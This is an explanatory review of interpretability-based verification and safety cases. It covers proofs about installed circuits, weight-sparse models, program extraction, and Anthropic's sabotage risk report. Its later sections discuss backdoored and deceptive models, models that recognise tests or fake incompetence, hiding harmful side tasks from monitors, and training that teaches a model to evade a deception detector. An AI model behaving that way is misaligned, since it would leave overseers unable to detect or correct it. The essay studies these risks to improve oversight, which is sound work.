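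For some kinds of network, no efficient prover can certify that a model has no hidden behaviour. This follows from the proof by Goldwasser and colleagues that someone can hide behaviour undetectably in such networks. If an efficient prover could certify the honest networks, it would still fail on the tampered ones, because the statement would be false. Anyone could then tell the two apart by running the prover, which contradicts the theorem. This limit applies to an inspector who receives only the finished weights. A developer that kept a trustworthy record of training, including where the random numbers came from, could give the inspector more evidence.

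## Is it easier to build a model around a known design?

Besides keeping a record of training, a developer can help an inspector by changing the model so that some of its workings follow a written design or are simple enough to read. The van's inspector never had to recover the selector, comparator and gate, because the engineer had drawn them before writing the code. Researchers have tried to get closer to that situation by installing a small mechanism in a trained model, by training models with very few connections, and by replacing the network with a program.

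### Installing a circuit and proving it

In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) studied a simple task in which the model has to choose the closing quotation mark, single or double, that matches the opening one in a text. A short reference program gives the right answer, so the requirement doesn't come from the model. Somani used a solver to check four properties of a circuit for a declared list of prompts.

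- *Equivalence:* on every prompt, the circuit chooses the same mark as the reference program.
- *Invariance:* changing parts of the prompt that should not matter never changes the choice.
- *Edge necessity:* for each connection in the circuit, there is a prompt on which deleting it changes the choice.
- *Robustness:* the choice stays the same if every entry of the final activations moves by up to ε.

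The robustness check is exact. If m is the right mark's lead over the wrong one, and u and v are the weights that turn the final activations into scores for the two marks, the choice is robust when

m > ε ‖u − v‖₁,

where the bars mean the sum of the absolute values of the entries. Only one linear step remains after the final activations, so the worst case doesn't compound as it did in the proofs about whole models.

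All four properties held in a tiny model with about 8,000 weights. For a model the size of the smallest GPT-2, Somani first had to remove components that solvers handle badly. The model rescales its running list at 25 points by dividing by a standard deviation. He replaced each rescaling with a fixed one during further training, and the loss rose by only 0.0087. He had already swapped two other components, so the total gap in loss from an ordinary GPT-2 was 0.0716, on a loss of 3.13.

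He then looked for circuits in this model, choosing them on one set of prompts and testing them on new ones. He tried the task with quotes and a related one with square and curly brackets.

| Prompts used to choose the circuit | New prompts | Quote circuit right | Bracket circuit right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 256 | 256 | 247 |
| 512 | 256 | 256 | 255 |
| 768 | 512 | 511 | 512 |

Getting 255 of 256 prompts right would please most interpretability researchers, but a proof must cover all 256. The bracket circuit got every new prompt right only after it grew to 340 connections and included all 144 of the model's attention heads, so it could hardly be called a circuit. Both tasks require finding the opening mark and copying its type, so the difference seems to come from how this model distributes the computation.

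So Somani built a quote circuit instead. He replaced two attention heads with short programs that choose which earlier words to read from, using only the words' identities and positions. When he then trained the whole model, it closed the quotes correctly, but he could delete both programs without changing its choices. The original model already had another way to close quotes, since it got 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts right with the two heads switched off. He therefore trained only the weights that carry the programs' output and froze the rest, so training could not create a new way around the programs.

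The finished circuit's three connections run from the words to the first MLP, from that MLP to one program head, and from that head to the output. The solver confirmed all four properties on the 1,280 prompts in about 67 seconds. Installing the programs raised the loss by about another 0.036, leaving it roughly 0.11 higher than an ordinary GPT-2's.

Somani concludes that at this scale "we must build the object we can verify". He notes that the result applies only to a modified model and a fixed list of prompts, and he reports a counterexample that the solver found for an input outside the list. He also acknowledges that running the circuit on 1,280 prompts would show what it chooses on them without a solver. The solver's main contribution is the robustness result, which covers infinitely many small changes to the activations.

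Two other limits matter more for safety. The proof compares only the two quotation marks, so it would still hold if the model ranked some third word above both. It also covers only the circuit with the rest of the network removed, and the complete model still contains the old route. That is harmless for quotation marks, since the two routes nearly always agree. But if a developer installed a verified mechanism for refusing dangerous requests, the rest of the network might still contain a route to answering them, and the proof would not cover it.

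### Training models to be sparse

Another option is to make the whole network easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers at OpenAI on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. The share they kept started at 100% and shrank over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

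The van's reviewer could see that only two lines write to `torque`, and sparsity makes a similar check possible in a transformer. In an ordinary transformer, nearly every neuron writes to nearly every entry of the running list, but in a sparse one a reader can list the few neurons that write to a given entry. An inspector can also safely leave a connection with a weight of zero out of the design, because it does nothing on any prompt, whereas a neuron that was quiet in testing might still act on other prompts.

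Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code, and looked for the smallest circuit that could do each one. The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same loss. To close a string, for example, a sparse model uses one neuron that detects quotation marks, another that distinguishes single from double, and an attention head that copies the type to the end. The task uses nine of the 41 connections between the parts of this circuit and the rest of the network.

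The best example for verification is a circuit that decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the detections over all the text so far, and treats a high average as a sign of a nested list. This description is enough to show that the method will fail on long lists. Two opening brackets in ten words give an average of 0.2, but in 100 words they give 0.02, so the circuit will treat a long nested list as flat. Gao and colleagues tried long lists, and the model failed as predicted. A stray opening bracket in a comment also made it close a flat list twice. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake on long lists.

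Here, comparing the design recovered from the model with the requirements set by Python's rules exposed a fault before anyone had found a prompt that triggered it. Interpreting each circuit took about a researcher-day, and the researchers picked three that looked simple.

#### Whether the circuits are faithful

Gao and colleagues checked that their circuits were sufficient by overwriting everything else with average values, and that they were necessary by deleting them. They acknowledge that the circuits don't fully pass a stricter test, in which any two activations that supposedly mean the same thing must be interchangeable. Drori's *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026), written during a fellowship programme at Anthropic, replicates the main results but reports evidence that the circuits do not match the model's true computations. A sparse model is easier to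 describe than an ordinary one, but researchers still have to test the description.

A solver can help check whether a program matches a circuit. Somani fitted a small program to the quote-tracking behaviour of one of OpenAI's sparse circuits, and the program agreed with every example in the data. The solver then found a three-symbol input that the program got wrong. A program for counting brackets passed the solver's check.

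Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tried to make a trace table for a network like the one for the van, with an entry for each weight instead of each line. They removed one weight at a time, found the text where this changed the model's predictions, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. They then put the weight back only where the rule applied. A rule passed if this undid at least 75% of the increase in loss from removing the weight, and if putting the weight back only where the rule didn't apply undid at most 25%. Rules that covered more than half of the text didn't count.

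For 15% of the surviving weights sampled in OpenAI's model, a one-line explanation passed reliably on fresh text. The figure was 9.6% in a sparse model trained on simple stories, 1.5% in the ordinary version of that model, and 0.4% in Pythia-70m, a small conventional language model. So sparsity helps a lot, but even in the best case 85% of the surviving weights still have no reliable one-line explanation.

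#### What sparsity costs

Gao and colleagues estimate that their models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of the same ability, for both training and use. Modern chips are built to multiply dense blocks of numbers, and they are inefficient when zeros are scattered among the weights. The researchers had trouble keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they say it will be infeasible to train frontier models this way. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao has since described the special training as a downside that they "put up with" to get clean circuits.

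They would therefore like to use sparse models to explain ordinary ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with a translator between the two sets of activations at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to close with a single quote. The effect was weaker on another task. To save computation, they suggest doing this only for narrow, important areas such as deception or refusal. The sparse model would then be a recovered design for the dense one, so the developer would again have to show that it is faithful.

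Limiting how many neurons fire is a less demanding kind of sparsity. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories that uses only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer at each word. Given a description of a neuron, another model correctly predicted whether it would fire in new text 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in an ordinary model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. Cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 reduced performance, and making the layers 2.3 times as wide would roughly make up for the loss. For 14 of 15 prompts, a circuit of at most 50 neurons reproduced the model's prediction, with a median of 12 neurons. But each circuit explains only a single prompt, like the Dallas graph.

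Researchers can also use a model whose parts are known to test their tools. Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE and a transcoder on one layer of such a model and compared the directions they found with those the neurons write. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the transcoder averaged 0.71 and the SAE 0.47. Both methods recovered the known parts only approximately, even though the model was tiny and built to suit them.

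### Running a program instead of the network

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, proposed running ordinary software in place of the trained network. They argued that networks are so powerful because they learn well, and that once a network has found a good method, ordinary software could carry it out just as efficiently. People would write the specification. AI would extract the method as code and prove that the code meets the specification, and secure hardware would run only code that has a proof. They didn't expect anyone to verify language models directly, because the models' inner workings seem "far too messy".

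Running the extracted program instead of the network would avoid two of the main difficulties with a recovered design. The program doesn't need to be faithful to the network, because the inspector checks the same program that runs. Whatever the extraction leaves unexplained stays in the network, which isn't run, so it can do no harm.

*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents an automatic version for small recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and update a set of numbers called the hidden state. The method first searches for the smallest network that does a task perfectly. It then looks for clusters in the hidden states, matches them to bits or whole numbers, and searches for short formulas that reproduce the updates.

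When a network learned to add binary numbers, its hidden states fell into four tight clusters, which is what two bits would produce. One bit turned out to be the current digit of the answer and the other the carry. If s and t are the next two input bits, the extracted rule is

- digit = carry XOR s XOR t,
- new carry = 1 if carry + s + t > 1, and otherwise 0.

This is the addition method children learn, but in base two, and the network learned it from examples. Michaud and colleagues then wrote a proof in Dafny, a language for verified programs, that the code correctly adds two binary numbers of any length.

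The method solved 32 of 62 such tasks, including parity, sums of the last few numbers, and the motion of an object under simple forces. It failed on addition in bases three to seven, finding the largest number so far, and checking whether parentheses balance. Some networks were too noisy for the method to read the clusters exactly, and others stored information in continuous quantities.

The resulting program may also be hard to read. Without some clean-up steps, the code for adding the last five numbers combines five variables with constants such as 190 and 472. With those steps, it stores five numbers and adds them up. Both programs can be checked by proof, but only the cleaned-up one would help an inspector who didn't already know what the network was for.

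Given examples of the same 62 tasks, GPT-4 Turbo wrote correct programs for 30, but it failed on 13 of the 32 that the extraction method solved. That comparison is nearly three years old, and a current model could probably write most of the 62 programs directly. If a task has a short program, developers may no longer need to extract it from a network. Extraction would be most valuable for abilities that nobody can program, such as holding a conversation, but no one has extracted a program for any of these.

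In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark conjectures that the more intelligent a network is, the larger the share of its knowledge that can be turned into code. Cats can't write down anything they know, and people can write down a modest fraction. Even if he is right, the rest could include most of what makes a language model useful. Gao and colleagues say capable models may do complex things in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". Tegmark and Omohundro worry that an AI able to turn all its own knowledge into code might already be as capable as the systems they want to control.

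### What an inspector gets, and at what price

| | Installed circuit | Sparse training | Extracted program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | Somani | Gao and colleagues | Michaud and colleagues |
| What the checks cover | One circuit in a modified model | The trained model's own circuits | A program that replaces the network |
| Kind of check | Proof over 1,280 prompts | Ablation and predictions on new inputs | Proof for all inputs, done for binary addition |
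| Cost in capability | Loss about 0.11 higher | 100 to 1,000 times the computing for the same ability | None on 32 tasks, but no program for the other 30 |
| Largest scale shown | GPT-2 small, one task | Tens of millions of nonzero weights, 20 small coding tasks | Small recurrent networks on lists of up to 20 items |

Extraction is the closest to ordinary engineering because it gives an inspector software and a specification, which existing methods can handle. It is also the furthest from working on a frontier model. Installing a circuit reduces the model's ability the least and works on the largest network with a proof of this kind. However, the developer has to repeat the work for each behaviour, and nearly all of the network stays as opaque as before.

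Sparse training is the only one of the three that tries to make a whole language model readable, and its drawback is the hardest to avoid. A developer who spent a frontier budget on it would get a model about as capable as an ordinary one trained with a hundredth or a thousandth of the computing. Gao and colleagues hope to reach the level of GPT-3, which dates from 2020. Companies competing on ability are very unlikely to accept such a loss in their main products, though a sparse model might be good enough for a narrow job that needs close inspection.

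Tegmark and Omohundro also describe leaving the model as it is and verifying the equipment around it. A DNA synthesiser, for example, would run an order only if it came with a proof that it met a written safety rule, whichever AI had placed the order. Like the speed limiter, this check needs a rule about something it can measure, and no sensor can detect whether a model is misleading its user.

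## What would a safety argument based on interpretability say?

No developer can yet offer a proven circuit for everything that matters in a frontier model, or a verified program to run in its place. Companies release the models anyway, and someone has to give reasons to think each release is safe. In the nuclear, aerospace and car industries, engineers do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The practice began formally in Britain's nuclear industry in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026).

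Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues adapted the idea to advanced AI in *Safety Cases* (2024). A developer could argue that its model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, that it would behave well even though it could do harm, or that trustworthy AI advisers consider it safe. Interpretability is mostly relevant to whether a capable model would behave well, because a developer can test a model's abilities and the controls on it more directly than its intentions.

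### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case for the van's speed limiter might look like this:

- *Claim:* the motor gets no torque when the van is travelling at 90 km/h or more.
- *Evidence:* the source code, a reviewer's report on it, and test results for the two speed sensors.
- *Argument:* the review found that the limiter passes on torque only when the selected speed is below 90. The selected speed is the higher of the two readings, and at least one sensor never reads low. So the motor gets no torque at 90 or above.

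A reader can find the argument's assumptions. If both sensors read 5% low, the claim is false, even though the code is perfect and the reviewer made no mistake. Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram in which each claim rests on smaller claims and finally on evidence. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published framework for AI that puts evidence directly under the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, with no argument in between. A reader might not notice that such a case assumes the model performed as well as it could on the hacking tests.

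Interpretability can provide evidence by recovering a model's design or by supplying an internal detector. A reviewer with the recovered design can work out what the model will do in cases nobody has tried, while a detector only signals that something is happening now. For example, an engineer could fit the van with a warning light that comes on if the motor gets torque above 90 km/h. The light would come on the first time van 4471 went too fast, but a reviewer reading the code would find the special line before anyone sold the van.

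### Tests that the model may recognise

The main reason to look inside a model is that it may behave differently when someone is testing it. In *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations*, Hubinger (2023) worried that a model might try to deceive its testers, either because it has aims of its own or because it is predicting what an AI with such aims would do. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared testing for deceit to asking people whether they are terrorists, which has some use but is obviously unreliable. Anthropic has since found evidence for this worry in Claude's activations, where signs of test recognition were far more common in tests than in real conversations.

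Hubinger thinks the problem is much worse for alignment than for capabilities. If a model hides its skill at hacking, developers can train it on hacking tasks, which will tend to bring the skill out. A model that only pretends to be well behaved already gets good scores, so training has nothing to correct. He concluded in *When can we trust model evaluations?* that behavioural tests may be enough for capabilities, but evaluating alignment probably requires some understanding of the model.

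Researchers can test whether a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, even without having its full design. They can suppress its representation of "this is a test" and see whether it behaves worse, though the model may still recognise the test in some other way.

### Judging the developer's understanding

Hubinger proposed that evaluators should judge the developer as well as the model. His reasoning has three steps:

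1. Checking a finished model for deception may mean outwitting a capable adversary, whereas training a model that never becomes deceptive need not.
2. An evaluator should therefore ask whether the developer knows what sort of model it got and why it got it.
3. The required level of understanding should rise with the model's capabilities, which behavioural tests can measure.

He said such a standard should demand enough understanding to catch dangerous failures, without prescribing any particular method. He thought interpretability should be one way to meet the standard, but he explicitly did not want to base the standard on mechanistic interpretability. He knew of no clear case in which anyone had understood a model well enough.

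He also did not know how to measure understanding. He considered causal scrubbing, which randomises whatever should be irrelevant if an explanation is right and checks that the model still behaves the same way. The explanation "every part of the model matters" passes that test because it leaves nothing to randomise. He also considered auditing games, in which one team plants a fault in a model and another tries to find it. The games measure how good the tools are, but not how well a developer understands a particular model. Scoring developers on how well they predict their model's behaviour is also flawed, because a developer could train a similar model and watch what it does without understanding either model.

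Hubinger added in comments on his post that a standard should give worst-case guarantees, because a good average over a narrow set of inputs would have the same weakness as behavioural testing. A commenter described experiments at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, that penalise large explanations and let an adversary exploit whatever is labelled unimportant in the explanation. This is close to the pessimal ablation that Gross and colleagues later used in their proofs, and their work shows how demanding such strictness is.

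His most practical suggestion was to ask developers to explain each failure after it happens. A developer that had correctly explained every previous failure would have shown a good deal of understanding. Air accident investigators already work this way. Asking for explanations afterwards would not help with a failure that nobody can recover from.

Hubinger's standard requires neither a recovered design nor a detector. A recovered design would clearly be a good way to meet it, but nearly four years later there is still no agreed test of whether a developer understands its model.

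### Monitoring features of concern

The best-known interpretability safety case is hypothetical. Grosse (2024), in *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components*, imagined how Anthropic might justify releasing a model at AI Safety Level 4. The company's safety policy uses that level for models that could, for example, help cause a catastrophe or do AI research on their own. Such a model might be able to sabotage its own evaluation. The sketch based on interpretability runs roughly as follows:

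1. Researchers use sparse autoencoders or a similar method to find features of high concern, such as one for the intention to carry out a harmful plan.
2. They deliberately train some models to misbehave. They switch the features off in these "model organisms" and check that the misbehaviour stops.
3. One team builds more model organisms, and another team tries to catch them with the interpretability tools.
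4. The developer monitors the features while the released model is in use, both inside and outside the company.
5. If the features activate more than a handful of times, the developer withdraws the model and returns to a weaker one.

The intended conclusion is that the model can't sabotage the company or undermine its oversight without setting off the monitoring.

The argument is weakest where it generalizes from the model organisms to the released model. Switching a feature off can show that one model organism needed it to cause harm, but another model may be able to cause the same harm without it. For example, a model might learn to leave out security checks because shorter programs scored better in training. It could then seriously weaken the company's software without representing any harmful plan.

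One commenter would nevertheless put the chance of catching a given attempt above 80%, cutting the risk more than fivefold, if the feature were necessary in every case across a diverse and realistic set of model organisms and researchers found it without much searching among those cases. The commenter thought researchers were unlikely to find such a feature. An 80% chance would be very valuable, but it falls well short of showing that sabotage is impossible without an alarm.

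In this sketch, interpretability supplies a detector, and the developer doesn't need to know how the model produces any behaviour. A classifier trained to recognise sabotage from the model's activations could replace the features without changing the rest of the argument.

The withdrawal rule also requires a detector with an extremely low false-positive rate. Suppose "a handful" means five, and the service handles 100 million conversations a day. To run for a year without a false withdrawal, the detector could raise a false alarm no more than about once in seven billion conversations. The best results that Seth and Sankarapu cite for detecting deception with probes have a false-positive rate of 1%. The developer would probably investigate each alarm before acting, as the sketch envisages, but someone would still have to decide, under commercial pressure, which alarms counted.

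#### Finding features that almost never activate

*Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill's Shortform* points out that the withdrawal rule makes the features hard to find. If a feature activates more than a handful of times in use, the developer has to withdraw the model, so an acceptable model will hardly ever activate it. But sparse autoencoders generally learn only features that occur in the data, and researchers usually label a feature by reading passages that activate it.

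He suggested several ways around this. Researchers could learn the features from the model as it was before safety training and hope that they carry over to the trained model. They could record the model's activations while it reads transcripts of harmful behaviour that it didn't produce. They could also prompt the model to misbehave or disturb its activations until it did, though developers don't want a model that will attempt a catastrophe when asked. All of these methods assume that a feature learned in an artificial setting will also activate when the model genuinely misbehaves.

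The problem is easier for features that matter only in some contexts. For example, researchers could learn a feature for deception from scenes where a model lies while playing a dishonest car salesman, then watch for that feature when the model assures someone that a program is safe. They would still have to check that it is the same feature in both settings.

A reply on behalf of the sketch agreed that finding these features is an open problem and may prove impossible. It suggested a combined rule that sets off the alarm when a feature for harmful intent is active and features for fictional characters are not. Developers could also monitor circuits instead of single features. Combined rules would reduce false alarms, but they wouldn't help with a feature that researchers never found, and sparse autoencoders are most likely to miss rare features. On model organisms, Goldowsky-Dill thought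 that models with poisoned training data were feasible, but that realistic schemers would be hard to make.

Grosse's post presents all three sketches as hypothetical examples and acknowledges that none fully succeeds in addressing the risk of sabotage.

### Adding internal evidence to outside audits

Seth and Sankarapu reviewed 21 laws, treaties and policies and concluded that the strictest presuppose deeper access to models than outside evaluators usually get. They call a safety claim *fragile*, even if it is true, when no independent party can check it reproducibly or the evidence doesn't support it.

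Their classification of claims gives the clearest account of where behavioural evidence runs out.

| Claim | Behavioural evidence | Mechanistic evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Bias or errors stay within stated bounds | Sufficient | Not needed |
| The model has a capability | Sufficient | Not needed |
| The model has no hidden objective | Insufficient | Needed |
| The model does not deceive | Insufficient | Needed |

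In the table, "needed" doesn't mean "sufficient". The table also has no row for the claim that a model *lacks* a dangerous capability. Seth and Sankarapu think behavioural evidence can support narrow limits on capability but not a limit on catastrophic capability. Hubinger is more optimistic because developers can train a model on a task to see what it can do.

One proposal is a voluntary pilot in which developers give outside evaluators three kinds of internal evidence alongside the usual test results. For example, the evidence could be used to assess the claim that a model refuses detailed requests for help with making biological weapons.

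- *A probe:* a small classifier reads the model's activations and predicts whether a prompt is one that the model should refuse. It must reach an AUROC of at least 0.95, which means that it scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one at least 95% of the time.
- *Activation patching:* researchers identify components and show that removing them lowers the refusal rate by at least 1.5 standard deviations.
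- *A before-and-after comparison:* the probe's direction or the circuit must have emerged during safety training.

The evaluator would repeat the tests in a secure computing environment, within a fixed limit such as one day on a single high-end chip, and publish the result even if the tests failed.

The pilot adds a detector and a partial circuit, but the evaluator compares scores with thresholds and never checks the model against a description of how refusal works. Seth and Sankarapu want internal evidence because behavioural tests can't support claims of absence, such as "the model has no hidden objective". Yet the pilot excludes these claims, because every claim must have the form "the model reliably does this in that context" and be decidable on a set of test prompts. The pilot would therefore strengthen a claim that ordinary refusal tests already address fairly well.

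#### Objections to the pilot

Seth and Sankarapu think the strongest objection to their proposal is that it might replace one kind of fragile assurance with another that looks more scientific. A probe can score well by detecting information the model doesn't use, and a developer could train a model to pass the tests. They reply that no single test is decisive, and that agreement among three independent tests is harder to produce by accident or by cheating. If the pilot fails to make internal evidence reproducible, they think governments should demand less ambitious claims rather than accept weaker proof.

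The tests are less independent than this reply suggests, because they can all use the same prompts. If every harmful prompt in the set names a pathogen, a model that refuses only when a prompt names a pathogen can pass all three tests and still answer someone who describes the pathogen without naming it.

Others object that interpretability is too immature for regulators to rely on, which is why Seth and Sankarapu make their pilot voluntary. Probes and smaller patching experiments are feasible today on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Full patching on models above 400 billion parameters, and comparisons with the model as it was before safety training, are not yet feasible inside a secure environment. The pilot is therefore least ready for the models that worry regulators most.

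Another objection is that developers should limit what a model can do, because this reduces risk whatever the model's intentions. Seth and Sankarapu reply that limits and internal evidence address different questions. They argue that evidence about a model continues to apply to the model even if the developer stops maintaining the limits. But the evidence applies to a particular set of weights, which the next round of training can change.

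### One layer of protection, or a reliable scan?

Amodei's essay compares interpretability to an MRI scan for AI. Developers would scan a model for problems such as tendencies to lie or seek power and vulnerability to jailbreaks, try to correct what they found, and scan again. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei himself was more cautious, betting strongly that interpretability would reliably diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within five to ten years, or by 2030 to 2035.

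A scan of this kind would be a broad set of detectors. It could find a hidden motive, but a clean scan would support the claim that a model has none only if we knew how often the scan misses one. Anthropic's experience so far suggests that it misses a lot, since even the best-equipped automated auditor usually failed to find a planted motivation. With 2027 less than a month away, the company looks unlikely to meet its goal soon.

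Within weeks of Amodei's essay, Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, argued against his own earlier view that only interpretability can reveal a deceptive AI. The reasoning behind that view was that such an AI can easily fake what it says but not what it thinks. Nanda replied that this holds behavioral and interpretability evidence to different standards, because interpretability has deep problems too, including superposition and the errors in its best tools. He also asked how anyone could prove that a model contains no circuit for deception, and whether understanding 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model would be enough.

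One reader proposed running only the part of the model that researchers understand. If they understood 99.9% of the model, they could leave out the remaining 0.1%, where the deception might be. Nanda answered that today's explanations can contain information that their labels omit. For example, a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction contains exact activation values, which might pass on more than the label "bank that lends money" describes. The proposal resembles replacing a network with a program, and it would work only if people understood every value the program used.

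Nanda's alternative is to combine imperfect methods whose failures are unrelated. Suppose reading a model's written reasoning catches 90% of sabotage attempts and an internal detector catches 80%. If their failures are unrelated, only 2% of attempts get past both. But if every attempt missed by the first method is also missed by the detector, 10% get through, the same as without the detector. Nanda suggested that "high reliability" might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. Three methods that each catch 90% would reach that figure if their failures were unrelated. A model clever enough to fool one method might well fool the others, so a safety case would need evidence that the failures are unrelated.

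In 80,000 Hours' *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Wiblin summed up Nanda's more modest hope as picking up 90% of the concepts a model is using 90% of the time, alongside other techniques. Nanda called himself "a big convert to probes", which he described as simple and boring but effective. He had given up on interpretability as a guarantee that a model isn't deceptive, but he doubted that anything else could provide one.

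Nanda made one exception to his forecast, saying he couldn't predict what large numbers of highly capable AI researchers might achieve in interpretability. AI agents already label neurons and write formal proofs, so his forecast is less secure than it was in 2025. On the present evidence, though, his view of interpretability as one useful layer is easier to defend than Amodei's hope for a reliable scan. Barez and colleagues are similarly cautious, finding it unclear whether current interpretability methods are suitable or sufficient for the critical failures that behavioural methods handle badly.

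### What assurance specialists object to

Feakins, Habli and Morgan, who work on safety assurance and law at the University of York, think AI researchers use the term "safety case" without following much of the practice behind it. In established industries, engineers start a safety case when development starts and update it until the system goes out of service, while AI researchers mostly make safety arguments about a finished model at release. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not merely because it passed its tests. A case written only at the end can become "paper safety", a document that justifies a decision already made.

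Clymer and colleagues concentrated on release decisions, but noted that their framework could also cover decisions about whether to continue training. Researchers connected with the UK AI Security Institute have begun to discuss earlier stages, though Feakins and colleagues find that they give little detail. Real safety cases may also differ from the sketches, since Bowman (2025) reported in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that working with actual deployments at Anthropic exposed constraints that hypothetical exercises had missed.

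The criticism matters for interpretability because a developer can ruin a detector during training. If the developer penalises a model whenever a "deception" feature activates, the model may learn to deceive without activating it, and monitoring that feature would then give false reassurance. Grosse's sketches include the precaution that developers should not train on any feature the safety case relies on. Nobody can confirm from the finished weights that developers followed this precaution, so the safety case needs training records, which is what Feakins and colleagues mean by evidence from the whole life of the system.

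Records of a language model's development can't fully make up for the missing design, because even perfect records would not describe the mechanisms that training produced.

### A worked argument for an absence claim

Suppose a company wants to release a coding assistant and make this claim:

*The assistant has no hidden function that makes its code less secure because of something irrelevant, such as the date, the customer's name or a sign that nobody is checking.*

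An honest argument could go as follows.

| Premise | Evidence | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Code should be equally secure whatever the date, the customer or the level of supervision. | A security policy that the company wrote without reference to the model | Strong |
| The researchers' tools find hidden functions of the kinds that colleagues have planted in other models. | Blind auditing games | Partial |
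| The researchers used the tools on the assistant and found no hidden function. | The audit record | Strong |
| **Any hidden function in the assistant would be of a kind that the tools can find.** | **None** | **Unsupported** |
| The company runs the same weights that the researchers examined. | A digital fingerprint of the weights | Strong |

If all five premises are true, the claim follows. The premise about planted functions needs to include a miss rate. If the researchers audit 20 models with planted functions and find every function, they can say with 95% confidence that their tools miss fewer than 14% of such functions. Lowering that figure to 0.1% would take about 3,000 models without a miss. In one exercise, researchers at Anthropic audited models that included three saboteurs. The company's automated auditor found only one, and a person reading the most suspicious transcripts caught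 the other two. Even if the auditor had found all three, its miss rate could still be as high as 63% at the same confidence level.

Auditing games cannot support the premise in bold, however many are run. People who plant a function know what kind it is, so the games test only kinds of function that somebody has thought of. Functions that arise in ordinary training, or that an attacker hides carefully, may be of other kinds. Evidence for the premise would have to come from a recovered design that accounts for every unintended function. This is one of the four conditions for using a recovered design in verification, and nobody has a design of a language model that meets it.

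Without that premise, the company can still make a narrower claim. It can list the kinds of hidden function that researchers looked for, state how often their tools find planted examples of each, and report that they found none in the assistant. A regulator could reasonably give that claim some weight if the company also limits the damage that other kinds of hidden function could do, for example by having people review every change the assistant makes to security-critical code.

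## How much does interpretability count in developers' safety arguments now?

Anthropic once expected to need much more from interpretability than a list of the faults its tools can find. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted in September 2023, publicly committed it to adding safety measures as its models became more capable, but left the measures for AI Safety Level 4 unwritten. In announcing the policy, Anthropic warned that those measures might depend on unsolved research problems, such as using interpretability to "demonstrate mechanistically" that a model is unlikely to do certain catastrophic things. Achieving this would provide something close to a recovered design of the model.

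The policy itself was already vaguer. Anthropic (2023) offered an "early guess" that Level 4 would require enough progress in interpretability, alignment training and evaluations to make an "affirmative case" that its models won't autonomously try to undermine safety measures or cause a large-scale catastrophe.

By October 2025 the wording had changed again. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) quotes a version that requires the affirmative case to identify the main risks from models with misaligned goals and explain how the company has reduced them to acceptable levels. The case would describe evidence on capabilities, alignment, and safeguards such as monitoring. The passage doesn't mention interpretability, though the company could offer it as evidence on alignment.

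Anthropic had labelled the 2023 text a guess, so the change didn't break a promise, but it made the claim easier to support. "Our models will not attempt this" claims that a behaviour is absent, while "the risk is acceptable" can also rest on the model being too weak to succeed or on someone watching it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now has a chapter on regular risk reports, with a procedure for external review.

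### The pilot report on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic rehearsed an affirmative case before its policy required one. The pilot report, which it released in October 2025, concerned *sabotage*, meaning misaligned actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic (2025) judged the risk from Claude Opus 4 to be very low but not negligible, and built the argument on three general claims:

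- *Claim 1:* Opus 4 is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially ones that need more than tens of minutes of independent work.
- *Claim 2:* On complex tasks, it can't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when someone prompts it to.
- *Claim 3:* It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay the same from one interaction to the next.

Claim 3 is a claim that something is absent, which Seth and Sankarapu think good behaviour can't establish. Claim 2 is Anthropic's way around this objection, because Opus 4's good behaviour does count as evidence if the model is bad at concealment.

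The evidence for Claim 2 was behavioural. In one test, SHADE-Arena, a model has to complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task without a monitor noticing the harmful one. When Opus 4 could write out its reasoning first, it could not avoid mentioning the side task. In another test, it had to do deliberately poor machine learning research while a weaker model monitored it. It generally either sabotaged the work so obviously that the monitor would catch it or did adequate work. Anthropic admitted that it was not highly confident it had drawn out the model's best efforts.

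A model might also pretend to be incompetent. Anthropic's main reason for doubting that Opus 4 was doing this was that earlier Claude models had been unreliable in the same ways, with each a little better than the last. For Opus 4 to be faking, models would have had to jump from real unreliability to high reliability, and at the same time acquire both the ability and the inclination to hide it. Anthropic wrote that if it had not already deployed similar models, it would hope to rely "somewhat more" on evidence from the model's internals.

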